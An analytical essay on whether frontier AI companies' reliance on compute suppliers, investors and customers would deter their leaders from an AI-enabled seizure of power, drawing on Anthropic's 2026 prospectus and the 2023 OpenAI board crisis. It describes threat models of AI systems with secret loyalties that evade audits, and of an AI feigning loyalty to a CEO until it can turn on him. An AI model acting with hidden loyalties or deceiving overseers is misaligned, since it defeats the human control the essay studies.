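# Dependence of frontier AI companies on customers, investors and compute partners as a deterrent to seizing power

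## How dependence on outside partners is supposed to deter a seizure of power

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are at or near the most capable level of the day. Most of them depend on outsiders. They rent data centres and buy chips from other firms, raise money from investors because their costs exceed their revenue, and sell to governments, businesses and the public. Some researchers fear that the leaders of such a company could one day use its AI to take control of a state. One reply is that an open attempt would lose the company the support of these outsiders, and that leaders who understand this will not try.

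People inside the industry share some of the worry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, ranked the dangers of AI in a January 2026 essay and put AI companies just after authoritarian governments, which he admitted was awkward for someone in his job. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted him as uneasy that power had become concentrated in a few firms "almost overnight, almost by accident". He was speaking of concentrated power in general, which is broader than a seizure of power.

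### What a seizure of power would look like

A seizure of power, or power grab, is an attempt by a small group to take illegitimate control of a state or of comparable power. The concern here is attempts by a company's own leaders. Growing rich, lobbying hard or beating every competitor does not count, though any of these might make a later seizure easier. The most detailed treatment is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, from Forethought, a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They consider coups by heads of state and generals as well as by company executives, and they assume AI systems far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, able to outdo the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

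Coups have always needed people. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, by the count that Davidson and his colleagues cite, but they have been rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Plotters do not need most of the army, as Davidson explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*), drawing on a book by Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that nobody wants a bloodbath, so soldiers side with whoever they think will win. Plotters who take the radio station and announce a victory can bring that victory about if nobody contradicts them. In 1967, sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

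Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that three risk factors could reduce the need for human help in seizing power: AI workers loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities.

Today a chief executive who wanted something criminal done would have to ask engineers, who might refuse, resign or call a journalist. If AI systems do the engineers' work and obey the chief executive, the chief executive no longer needs people who might refuse. The Forethought report describes a milder way this could start. A laboratory builds an AI to replace its senior engineers. Some staff want it to have ethical limits beyond the law, but management overrules them because the limits would hurt productivity. Nobody has plotted anything, but the system will now carry out unethical instructions as long as they are legal, and planting a hidden loyalty in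 the next model may well be legal.

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve the ministry or army that bought it but secretly works for someone else. Davidson and his two colleagues think executives at a leading laboratory are the most likely beneficiaries. If the laboratory's internal systems were secretly loyal to the chief executive, they could pass that loyalty on to each new generation, and eventually to the systems the military uses. The three thought this would be very difficult to do unnoticed with the models of early 2025, but expected better AI to make it easier.

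Exclusive access means that a few people have capabilities that everyone else lacks. Rising costs reduce the number of companies at the frontier, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research may pull far ahead of the others. Inside that company, staff may lose access to the most dangerous models on safety grounds while the chief executive keeps it. Outsiders might never learn how wide the gap was. According to the Forethought report, published in April 2025, no known rule required companies to publicly disclose what their internal models could do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the models that companies run in-house, centres on the same worry and attributes the secrecy and speed of a possible coup to governments' lack of oversight of such models.

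Nobody knows how likely a seizure of power is. When Filan pressed Davidson for a number, he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He reached it by assuming a roughly 40% chance that a company executive would decide to do something egregious and a roughly 40% chance that it would then work. He also wondered whether the figure should be higher, since a head of state might be the plotter instead. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, gives its members' guesses of the chance that a chief executive becomes dictator, assuming AI systems do not take over by themselves. They range from 2% to 20%. Neither estimate has a separate term for what customers, investors or suppliers would do. If these outsiders deter anyone, they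 do so when an executive is deciding whether to try.

### The partners and what they supply

A partner is any outside body that supplies the company with money, goods or services, or buys from it. Several partners supply compute, the processing power companies use to train and run AI models, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. A cloud host is a company that owns or operates the data centres where a laboratory rents compute.

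| Partner | What it supplies | What its withdrawal would take away |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts | Compute for training models and for running them | The ability to run models at all, unless the company has other data centres |
| Chip suppliers | Specialised processors, with software and technical support | New chips, and help with the old ones |
| Investors and lenders | Cash to cover spending that runs ahead of sales | The next funding round or loan |
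| Government customers | Revenue, official trust, and a place for the company's models inside the state | Contracts, and access to the state's own systems |
| Business customers | Revenue, and the spread of the company's models through the economy | Sales, often to a rival |
| Consumers | Subscriptions and a mass audience | Income and public goodwill |

A partner has more leverage the more its withdrawal would harm the company's leaders and the harder it would be for them to replace. A single consumer has almost none, but a cloud host that runs most of a company's models may have a great deal.

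### The argument at its strongest

If the leaders of a laboratory openly defied the government and turned their AI against it, they would often depend on servers housed by another firm. Rebels who seize rifles can keep using them without the manufacturer's cooperation, but the laboratory's leaders would need the servers throughout the attempt. The host could therefore cut off their access to the AI by shutting down the servers.

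Leaders of these companies also stand to lose their own wealth, which they tend to hold in shares. The share price depends on expected future sales, and those expectations would collapse once the attempt became known. A company that spends more than it earns could not wait for the anger to pass. Partners would find it easy to leave, because a compute provider that kept serving the plotters would look like an accomplice, and its staff, its shareholders and the government under attack would press it to stop. Business customers could switch to a rival AI company. The leaders would therefore have to keep every important partner content or deceive them all.

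Davidson gave Filan a historical parallel from Ghana, where soldiers who had taken power met such wide dissatisfaction that they handed the country back to a more democratic government. They could threaten people, but the country did not function without people's cooperation. In business, partners have already shown that they can sway an AI lab's leadership, though in OpenAI's case they used that influence to restore a leader. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Fortune (2023) noted that investors without a formal say could still withhold future funding. TIME recounted that he was back as chief executive in five days after pressure from Microsoft, venture investors and staff.

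Few authors argue in print that dependence on partners would deter a seizure of power, and few reject the idea. Forethought mainly proposes rules for AI behaviour, technical measures to enforce them, and wider access to powerful systems, but two passages come close to the partner argument. In one, Davidson and his colleagues reason that a leader who scrapped transparency or shared decision-making would hurt other powerful actors, who could resist. In the other, a footnote, they suggest encouraging firms that specialise in adapting models and selling access to them, and discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips. This fits the partner argument well, because a company that buys its chips depends on one more outsider. It would also spread capabilities among more firms, which may be the main reason for the suggestion.

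The doubters do not discuss partners directly either, but their doubts about checks in general apply to partners too. On AXRP, Davidson said he saw few effective checks in practice on the chief executives of AI companies. His co-author Hadshar, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, doubted that checks and balances that developed over centuries at human speed would carry over to AI speed. A chief executive can also hide growing economic power, and the Forethought report lists subsidiaries, companies owned by allies and misleading accounts as ways to do so. The report is concerned with governments trying to curb a monopoly, but misleading accounts would deceive a lender too.

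### Five conditions

For a partner's likely withdrawal to hold leaders back, five things have to be true together.

1. The partner sees the attempt. It has to notice that something is wrong and also recognise it as a seizure of power, when it might pass for aggressive business or a quarrel with a regulator.
2. The partner is willing to act. Leaving costs the partner money as well, and each may wait until it is confident that enough others will go too, which theorists call an assurance problem.
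3. The partner acts before the attempt is decided. What counts is the withdrawal time, from the partner's decision to withdraw until the company feels the loss.
4. The loss matters to the leaders.
5. The leaders expect all this beforehand. A host might be ready to pull the plug within the hour, and it will deter nobody if the leaders think that it would dither.

The requirement that the loss should matter is hard to meet. If the seizure succeeds, the company's leaders control the state, and they can order the host to reconnect them or simply take its data centre. A partner's withdrawal therefore hurts them only if it makes the attempt fail, or if the attempt fails anyway. But people who fail at a coup can expect prison, and a cancelled chip order matters little by comparison. So most of a partner's deterrent force probably comes from its ability to make the attempt fail, and partners differ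 widely in that ability. A cloud host might stop the AI systems in the middle of their work, while an investor who declines to join the next funding round does harm over months, by which time the attempt will have succeeded or failed.

Leaders' temperament matters as well. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, expects the heads of AI companies to see enormous personal reward in continued development even where it is risky for everyone else, because the job selects for believers in AI. That passage doesn't discuss coups, but a leader who thinks the prize is the whole future will not give much weight to losing a contract.

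### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. They show how the conditions combine and measure nothing.

Suppose a cloud host has a 0.3 probability of detecting an attempt to seize power and, if it does, a 0.5 probability of deciding to cut off service. The chance that it cuts off service is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15%. But if its contract requires 90 days' notice and the attempt takes 30 days, the cutoff comes at least 60 days too late, however willing the host is to act. With seven days' notice, the chance of a timely cutoff would be 15%, as long as the host detects the attempt and decides within the first 23 days.

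In general, a partner's deterrent is

expected cost = P(notices) × P(acts, if it notices) × P(in time, if it acts) × size of the loss,

where every term is the leaders' own estimate. If they believe that the host has only a 0.05 chance of noticing, the chance that they reckon with is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, however watchful the host really is.

Adding partners helps less when they learn of trouble from the same news, as they mostly do. Suppose a company has six partners, each with the same 0.3 chance of noticing and 0.5 chance of acting once it notices, and each able to leave in time. If they notice and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.85⁶, about 62%. If either all six notice or none does, the chance falls to 0.3 × (1 − 0.5⁶), just under 30%, and adding more partners cannot raise it above the 0.3 chance of noticing. One partner that can see inside the company may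 therefore be a stronger deterrent than a dozen that rely on the news.

### Open attempts, hidden attempts and temptation

An attempt to seize power is overt if outsiders can see it under way, and covert if they cannot see it until it has succeeded or failed. The argument that dependence on partners deters a seizure of power applies to overt attempts. Partners have almost no chance of noticing a covert attempt while it is under way, so their deterrent effect is also close to zero.

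This is a problem for the argument, because a company's leaders have the strongest reasons to hide an attempt to take power. Davidson told Filan that a president can gather power openly and claim legal authority at every stage, but a chief executive has no such claim over an army or a ministry. The company's route therefore depends on keeping its AI's loyalty secret. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, officials join an oversight committee and rival laboratories demand audits, but the company's AI is too far ahead for either to find anything. The scenario doesn't show customers, investors or suppliers obstructing the company.

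Outside partners may even help a company seize power without knowing it. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes two ways in which developers could take control. They could spread systems with a secret loyalty through the economy, the military and government, or they could build systems in-house that gather enough wealth and resources to overpower other institutions. The first route needs willing customers, above all in government, and each contract they sign advances the plan. The second can do without most customers for a while but still needs chips, data centres and the money to pay for them, so hosts and investors still matter there, if they can tell what they are supporting.

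Outsiders add to the risk that a secret plot to seize power will be discovered. Davidson pointed out that leaders who planned to give a model a hidden loyalty could not be sure what outside testing would find, or whether a new method would expose the loyalty years later. He thought that for most of the period in which AI was rapidly improving itself, the honest advice to such leaders might be that they could get caught. Customers are possible witnesses, though it is doubtful how much anyone outside a laboratory can learn about what happens inside it.

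The AI Futures Project describes a deterrent that does not depend on outside partners. An AI that serves the chief executive looks the same from outside as one that is exploiting him until it can turn on him, so a plotter would have to be unreasonably confident in the AI's loyalty. Filan had raised a similar hope with Davidson, who was not persuaded. Davidson replied that a company might have good evidence from its own tests that its AI was not scheming, and that a company willing to release a system has already accepted that risk. He granted that a plotter would want to deploy the AI faster than rivals do, and that a real fear of misaligned AI would slow the plotter down.

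Partners may be a stronger deterrent earlier, while leaders are only considering a seizure of power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suspect that many people who would seize power are opportunists, who act only if they happen to get an easy opening. A 15% chance of losing the servers at the worst moment could be enough to deter an opportunist, though not a fanatic. Partners would also have more time to respond. An attempt might take 30 days, but the steps that make it possible, such as shutting out auditors or cutting staff off from the strongest models, could take a year or two, which is long enough for a partner to give 90 days' notice and withdraw. Some of these steps are visible from outside, and a customer can object to them without accusing anyone of plotting to seize power.

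In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar leaves open whether power grabs are best stopped late, when they look like power grabs, or early, when they look like a gradual erosion of checks and balances. Partners face the same choice, and they would recognise an attempt most easily when they had the least time to respond. Deterrence by partners also assumes that the company still needs them. Davidson thinks that powerful enough AI could replace the people whose cooperation Ghana's soldiers lacked, and the Forethought report includes a sketch of a company whose AI brings in trillions of dollars and runs its own factories and robots before the government tries to break it up. If a company still rents its servers, deterrence depends heavily on how quickly the provider may lawfully switch them off, which depends on the contract.

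## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and what its contracts allow

AI companies and their suppliers seldom publish their contracts. Anthropic had to disclose a good deal about its own in the autumn of 2026, because a company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is probably the fullest public record of whom a frontier AI company depends on. It is dated 26 October, and the company amended it on 2 and 10 November. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised about $81.3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

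The total that Anthropic has agreed to spend grew from draft to draft. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft, gave a total of at least $518 billion in late September. The October filing left the total blank. Anthropic then reported $895.4 billion on 2 November and about $900.9 billion on 10 November, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

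Anthropic does not have to pay all of the September total, which is the sum of six contracts: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for chip leases connected with Broadcom, about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD, and $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's AI company. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom make up 80% of it, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Musk's company accounts for most of the rest, under a contract that could largely be ended with 90 days' notice.

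### Seven suppliers and their exit terms

Seven of the largest contracts stood as follows at the listing. The Broadcom figure dates from the October filing and the others from November.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Reported ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Mostly non-cancelable, except for a serious breach that goes uncorrected |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic may leave if Amazon commits a material breach and does not put it right |
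| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic may leave for Microsoft's breach, or drop capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year equipment leases | Neither side, except on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' written notice, after first periods that end in January and March 2027 |
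| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | To 2033 | The deal depends on financing that is not yet in place |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | To 2034 | Anthropic may end it, because Lambda missed a lease deadline |

The Google and Amazon contracts each set a minimum, and if Anthropic spends less, it must pay the difference. Sean (2026) calls this a true-up in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. If Anthropic spent only $100 billion with Google by July 2033, it would owe another $21.3 billion for capacity it had not used. Microsoft delivers capacity in blocks, and Anthropic can cancel any block that does not arrive. Anthropic also estimates that it will pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's AI chips (TPUs) between 2028 and 2031, but does not include this in its table of obligations.

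Anthropic leases TPUs that Broadcom produces, instead of renting time on somebody else's machines. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal from October in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company, which buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic. The chips therefore belong to a financial vehicle whose main interest is the rent. While Anthropic keeps paying, the owner cannot take the chips back just because it has begun to distrust Anthropic's leaders. A default usually means a missed payment or insolvency, though a lease can list other grounds. Missed payments are less likely than they look, because Anthropic may cover up to $42 billion of lease payments by issuing notes to Broadcom, at 9% interest or 13% if Anthropic's revenue falls short of agreed levels.

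Anthropic has begun to place leased chips in dedicated data centres that other firms run on its behalf, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the first of these opened in 2026 and that leases signed but not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to about $321.4 billion by 30 June. The firm that could stop the machines at once in such a data centre is its operator or its electricity supplier. The filing names Fluidstack, a data-centre company, as one provider of these services. Over the next two years, some of the power to interrupt Anthropic will probably move from three very large, well-known hosts to little-known landlords and operators.

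SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that makes the rival chatbot Grok, has the clearest withdrawal time. Anthropic announced the partnership on 6 May, and SpaceX disclosed the payments and exit terms in its prospectus later that month. According to the passage quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party can leave on 90 days' notice. Musk then wrote on X that the deal was a 180-day lease with mutual cancellation afterwards. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* pointed out that SpaceX had left this detail out of its prospectus. According to Dr. Web's *Colossus-Deal mit Anthropic*, Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips back, and he promised Anthropic a reasonable way out if that happened.

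The two companies have enlarged the deal several times since. The monthly payment should reach about $3.1 billion once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that if either side gave notice on the day each first period ends, service would stop around the end of April 2027 for one period and the end of June 2027 for the other. According to an unconfirmed account of a meeting with analysts that circulated in November, the contract would end in mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Nobody has reported that either side has given notice.

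This dependence is larger than the list of totals suggests. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI about $37 billion a year. Sean spreads the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft evenly over their terms and gets roughly $34 billion a year combined. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, since prices differ and Anthropic may spend more than the three minimums. Still, a direct competitor with a 90-day exit may soon supply Anthropic with about as much computing power as its three big cloud hosts combined. SpaceX has its own reasons to stay, since Anthropic brought in 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, according to Bloomberg.

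Ninety days' notice from SpaceXAI would be too slow to stop a 30-day attempt like the hypothetical one in the previous section. But if the preparation took a year or two, SpaceXAI would easily have time to give notice and leave, and it would not have to prove anything or give a reason. It could also leave because it wanted the chips for Grok, so Anthropic's leaders have little reason to connect the risk of losing this supplier with their own conduct.

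Nscale and Lambda are young cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips. Nscale is to provide about 460 megawatts in West Virginia for six years, according to a Reuters source cited in CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*. Technology writer Nick Patience noted on the day of the listing that the deal still lacked financing and that Anthropic had gained the right to drop Lambda. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal*, Nvidia holds the lease on the Texas site, a bitcoin mining company called Hut 8 builds and runs it, and Lambda sells the computing power. Each of these firms could delay Anthropic's capacity, which on paper gives Anthropic three more partners to keep content. But none of them is delivering much yet, and a threat to withhold chips that have not arrived can worry only leaders whose plans depend on them.

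### What "non-cancelable" binds

Four-fifths of Anthropic's September commitments were non-cancelable, meaning that Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. That term does not by itself prevent the hosts from ending service, since the same contract can give them several ways to do so.

The reported terms are one-sided, as Anthropic's wording on Microsoft shows. CNA quotes it as saying that the commitment "is non-cancelable except in the event of Microsoft's uncured material breach", which means Anthropic can cancel only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix the failure in the time allowed. CNA's report gives mutual terms only for the Broadcom leases. Neither that report nor Sean's account of the three cloud contracts gives any condition under which Google, Amazon or Microsoft could suspend or end service, for instance because Anthropic had broken a host's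 rules on acceptable use.

Anthropic's hosts may well have the right to cut off its access to compute before their contracts end. Standard cloud agreements commonly let the host suspend a customer that breaks its usage rules or endangers its systems, sometimes immediately. But a customer that commits $110 billion can bargain for better protection, so outsiders can't assume that the standard terms apply. Anthropic warns investors that suppliers could cause its access to compute to be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", and that this could hurt the business. The most important hosts could therefore need anywhere from minutes to the rest of the contract to withdraw.

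A host can cut off a customer even without a contractual right to do so, because it controls the machines. The contract only determines what the host would owe afterwards. If Amazon cut Anthropic off without legal grounds, it would lose the rest of its $110 billion and probably face a claim for damages. Losses that large would make a company hesitate to act on a rumour, a governance dispute or a worrying leak. During an open attempt to seize power, they would seem small next to the consequences of helping, and it is hard to imagine a court ordering a host to compensate the plotters for lost server time.

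Exit terms therefore matter most before an attempt becomes visible. If the contract lets a host leave when the AI company breaks usage rules, the host can respond to early warning signs. Otherwise it has to wait for evidence strong enough to justify breaching the contract, and by then it may have very little time.

The obligation to pay strengthens the hosts in one respect. Anthropic can't punish a host for asking awkward questions by taking its business elsewhere, because it would owe the money anyway. Moving its work to other providers would also be "costly, time-consuming", according to Anthropic, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. A host might therefore be in a good position to ask to inspect how Anthropic uses its servers, though this doesn't show that any host has asked.

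### How much one host could take away

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD, partly because capacity is scarce. According to the Wall Street Journal's reading of a draft prospectus, relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, the big hosts increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it wants, so it has turned to other suppliers. A host's withdrawal would limit Anthropic's capacity in the same way, but more severely. Spreading its dependence across more suppliers makes losing any one host less damaging, except perhaps Amazon, which Anthropic described in April as its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads".

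A company that lost one host could also choose which uses of compute to cut. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic used at most 27% of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 to serve customers. At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic manages all of its compute as "a single, shared resource", so it can presumably move chips between uses, although some work is tied to a particular chip family.

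Any attempt by Anthropic's leaders to seize power would rely on the computing capacity the company uses internally, since that is where AI systems would do the research, hacking or planning. If SpaceXAI left, Anthropic could slow down or turn away paying customers to keep its internal systems running, so it would lose revenue but the plot would be largely intact. Several hosts would probably have to act at about the same time to stop the internal work, and each would need some confidence that the others would act too.

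### Selling through the hosts

Anthropic also sells through its cloud hosts. A business that already uses Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud can buy access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through its existing account. The host bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Hindustan Times, drawing on Bloomberg, reported that these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Total revenue for the half-year was $16.3 billion, so sales through the hosts came to about $7.8 billion.

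The cloud companies that host Claude kept about 16% of their sales of it in 2025, or $351 million of $2.16 billion, according to the Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A host that wanted to put pressure on Anthropic's leaders could stop offering Claude while still supplying the company with computing power. Customers could still go to Anthropic directly, but a large organisation may take weeks or months to approve a new supplier, and the host could offer its own model in the meantime. Anthropic says in the prospectus that hosts could favour their own models anyway.

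The hosts also get some information from selling Claude. Anthropic says the hosts have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", which would help a host notice an unusual discount, such as Anthropic selling below cost to a ministry to get its models inside the state. The host would learn almost nothing from this about whether a model has a hidden loyalty or what Anthropic's internal systems are doing.

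Customers can withdraw faster than any supplier can. About $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by usage, against $789 million from subscriptions, and the company expects usage-based payment to dominate for the foreseeable future. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, and Anthropic warned that many of its largest clients had no long-term contract and could cut their spending or stop, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows surging costs* (2026). In practice, such a customer can leave as soon as it redirects its software to another model. Anthropic also warns that government hostility could damage its relations with commercial customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

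Anthropic's customer base has broadened since 2025. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, and about 250 spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. This makes Anthropic less vulnerable to losing any one customer, so each customer has less leverage over it.

Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand than computing power, so if a customer left, another would ordinarily take up the freed chips. In a boycott, the company could use the chips internally, but it would still have to pay its bills. Losing customers would therefore harm Anthropic's leaders only as quickly as the company ran out of money.

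### How long the money would last

On 30 September 2026 Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, or $131.9 billion together. The total had hardly moved since 30 June, when it stood at $131.7 billion, going by the filing's figures in the newsletter thezvi. In the twelve months after 30 September, $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due. If those were its only costs, the money would last

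131.9 ÷ 69.8 × 12 ≈ 22.7 months.

Anthropic also has other costs. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which puts operating costs at about $17.6 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up $9.9 billion of that, leaving around $7.7 billion for salaries, partner fees and everything else, or about $31 billion a year at that rate. Adding the $69.8 billion gives yearly costs of just over $100 billion. The next table shows how long the money lasts under different assumptions, with and without the $81.3 billion from the share offering.

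| Assumption | Months from $131.9 billion | Months with the offering added |
|---|---|---|
| Compute commitments only, no revenue | 23 | 37 |
| All costs, no revenue | 16 | 25 |
| All costs, half of third-quarter revenue | 24 | 38 |

These are rough estimates. They assume that commitments stay at their first-year level, but commitments will rise as more capacity arrives, so the longer periods are overstated. On the other hand, some operating costs are share-based pay, which uses no cash, and the fees to cloud hosts would shrink along with sales. Anthropic also has $14.8 billion in undrawn bank credit, though lenders might refuse to provide it in a scandal.

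If these figures are roughly right, even a total boycott would take more than a year to exhaust the company's money. Investors can therefore do little against a quick attempt to seize power, because they have already handed over their money and can only refuse to provide more. Shareholders could sell, and the fall in the share price would reduce the founders' personal wealth, but the company would not have to return the cash. Other shareholders could not easily vote the leaders out, since the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Amazon and Google, which have invested about $18 billion and $23 billion respectively, receive non-voting shares.

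Investors matter more over several years. Anthropic's commitments run to 2045, and $131.9 billion covers less than a sixth of them. The rest must come from sales, loans or new shares. Amazon has promised up to another $15 billion on certain conditions, and Google another $20 billion tied to performance targets. Leaders who spent two years preparing to take power would need this money to keep coming, and they might lose some of it if they took a visible step towards one-man control. That risk would not deter leaders who moved fast with the cash already in the bank.

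Cash protects Anthropic much less if a compute provider cuts off service. Money could replace the lost servers only if another provider had spare ones, and Anthropic says that compute is scarce and must be arranged 12 to 18 months ahead. A company with $131.9 billion in the bank could still be unable to run its models the following week. It could pay extra for whatever short-term capacity was on the market, but every seller would know why it needed the capacity.

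### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI, the other large independent laboratory, depends on a similar group of suppliers, with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon among its hosts. Its best-known data-centre project is Stargate, a $500 billion plan whose costs OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX expect to share. Outsiders know much less about OpenAI's terms than about Anthropic's. OpenAI filed its own prospectus confidentially, Tom's Hardware reports, and by late October it had postponed its listing until 2027. Until it files publicly, outsiders have no equivalent of Anthropic's table of commitments from which to work out who could leave OpenAI or how fast.

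Anthropic's suppliers may disclose some of the missing information in reports to their own shareholders. SpaceX's prospectus gave the price and exit terms of its Anthropic contract five months before Anthropic's own prospectus appeared. These reports are a poor substitute, however, because they omit important terms. SpaceX left out the contract's minimum term. Amazon reports its backlog, the revenue that customers have committed to but that it has not yet earned, which was roughly $578 billion on 30 September, but this figure doesn't show when Amazon may stop serving those customers.

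Secret terms can deter OpenAI's leaders as much as public ones, because the leaders have read their contracts. If Microsoft could suspend OpenAI within a day, they would take that into account. Secrecy affects the other partners more. A customer or smaller host deciding whether to break with OpenAI can't tell whether Oracle or Microsoft would be free to follow, and might wait to find out.

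## OpenAI in November 2023 and the power of investors

In November 2023, outsiders openly fought OpenAI's directors over who should lead the company and won in five days.

In 2023 a non-profit board governed OpenAI. Its directors had no duty to raise profits for shareholders, as TIME explains, and Altman had helped design this arrangement to shield the company's work from market pressure. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote and no seat on the board. The six directors were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

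### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Brockman lost his position as chairman and resigned that day.

Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back. The talks broke down on Sunday night, and the board appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company.

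On Monday, staff sent the directors a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 500 people signed it at first, and eventually more than 700 of about 770 employees did, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in Altman's firing. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him as new directors.

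### What each group could have withheld

Microsoft never publicly threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power, and Nadella kept saying that the partnership would continue. But Forbes reported that weekend that some investors wanted Microsoft to withhold cloud credits as part of a plan to make the board's position untenable. The credits mattered because, according to Semafor, Microsoft had so far handed over only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, and much of that money took the form of cloud computing. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's machines, so Microsoft could have severely damaged OpenAI within hours by cutting off access, whether or not the contract allowed it. Doing so would also have disrupted Microsoft's own customers, who used OpenAI's models through Microsoft products.

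Microsoft's job offer did more than a cutoff would have. Staff who resign over a principle usually lose their income and their project, but these staff could keep both, because Microsoft had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. The offer also removed the directors' best defence against pressure. According to the staff letter, the directors had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission, a belief that would make them hard to threaten. But if nearly everyone moved to Microsoft, the same researchers would continue the same work outside the non-profit's control.

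The venture investors had less leverage. Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, but the sale had not closed, and Thrive could withdraw at no cost. That would have hurt the staff, many of whom expected life-changing sums, but hardly affected the outside directors, who held no shares. The planned sale gave hundreds of employees a reason to push for Altman's return, though many may have signed the letter calling for it out of loyalty or because the directors explained so little.

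Some investors also considered suing. Their case would probably have been weak, since OpenAI had told them in its terms that its mission came before profit and that they should regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". A lawsuit would also have taken months.

The staff could leave at once and take most of OpenAI's ability to build models with them. They could also assure each other that they would not be acting alone, because each signature on their open letter made it safer for the next person to sign, and Microsoft's offer covered anyone who worried about being left behind. Customers and suppliers have no comparable way to see each other commit.

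### What the crisis implies about partners

Partners reversed a decision at the top of a frontier AI company within days, so it is hard to argue that they act too slowly to matter. But conditions were unusually favorable to them. The board announced the dismissal publicly, so nobody had to uncover it, and everyone could legally oppose it. The main partners wanted the same outcome, and the directors had no other source of staff or computing power.

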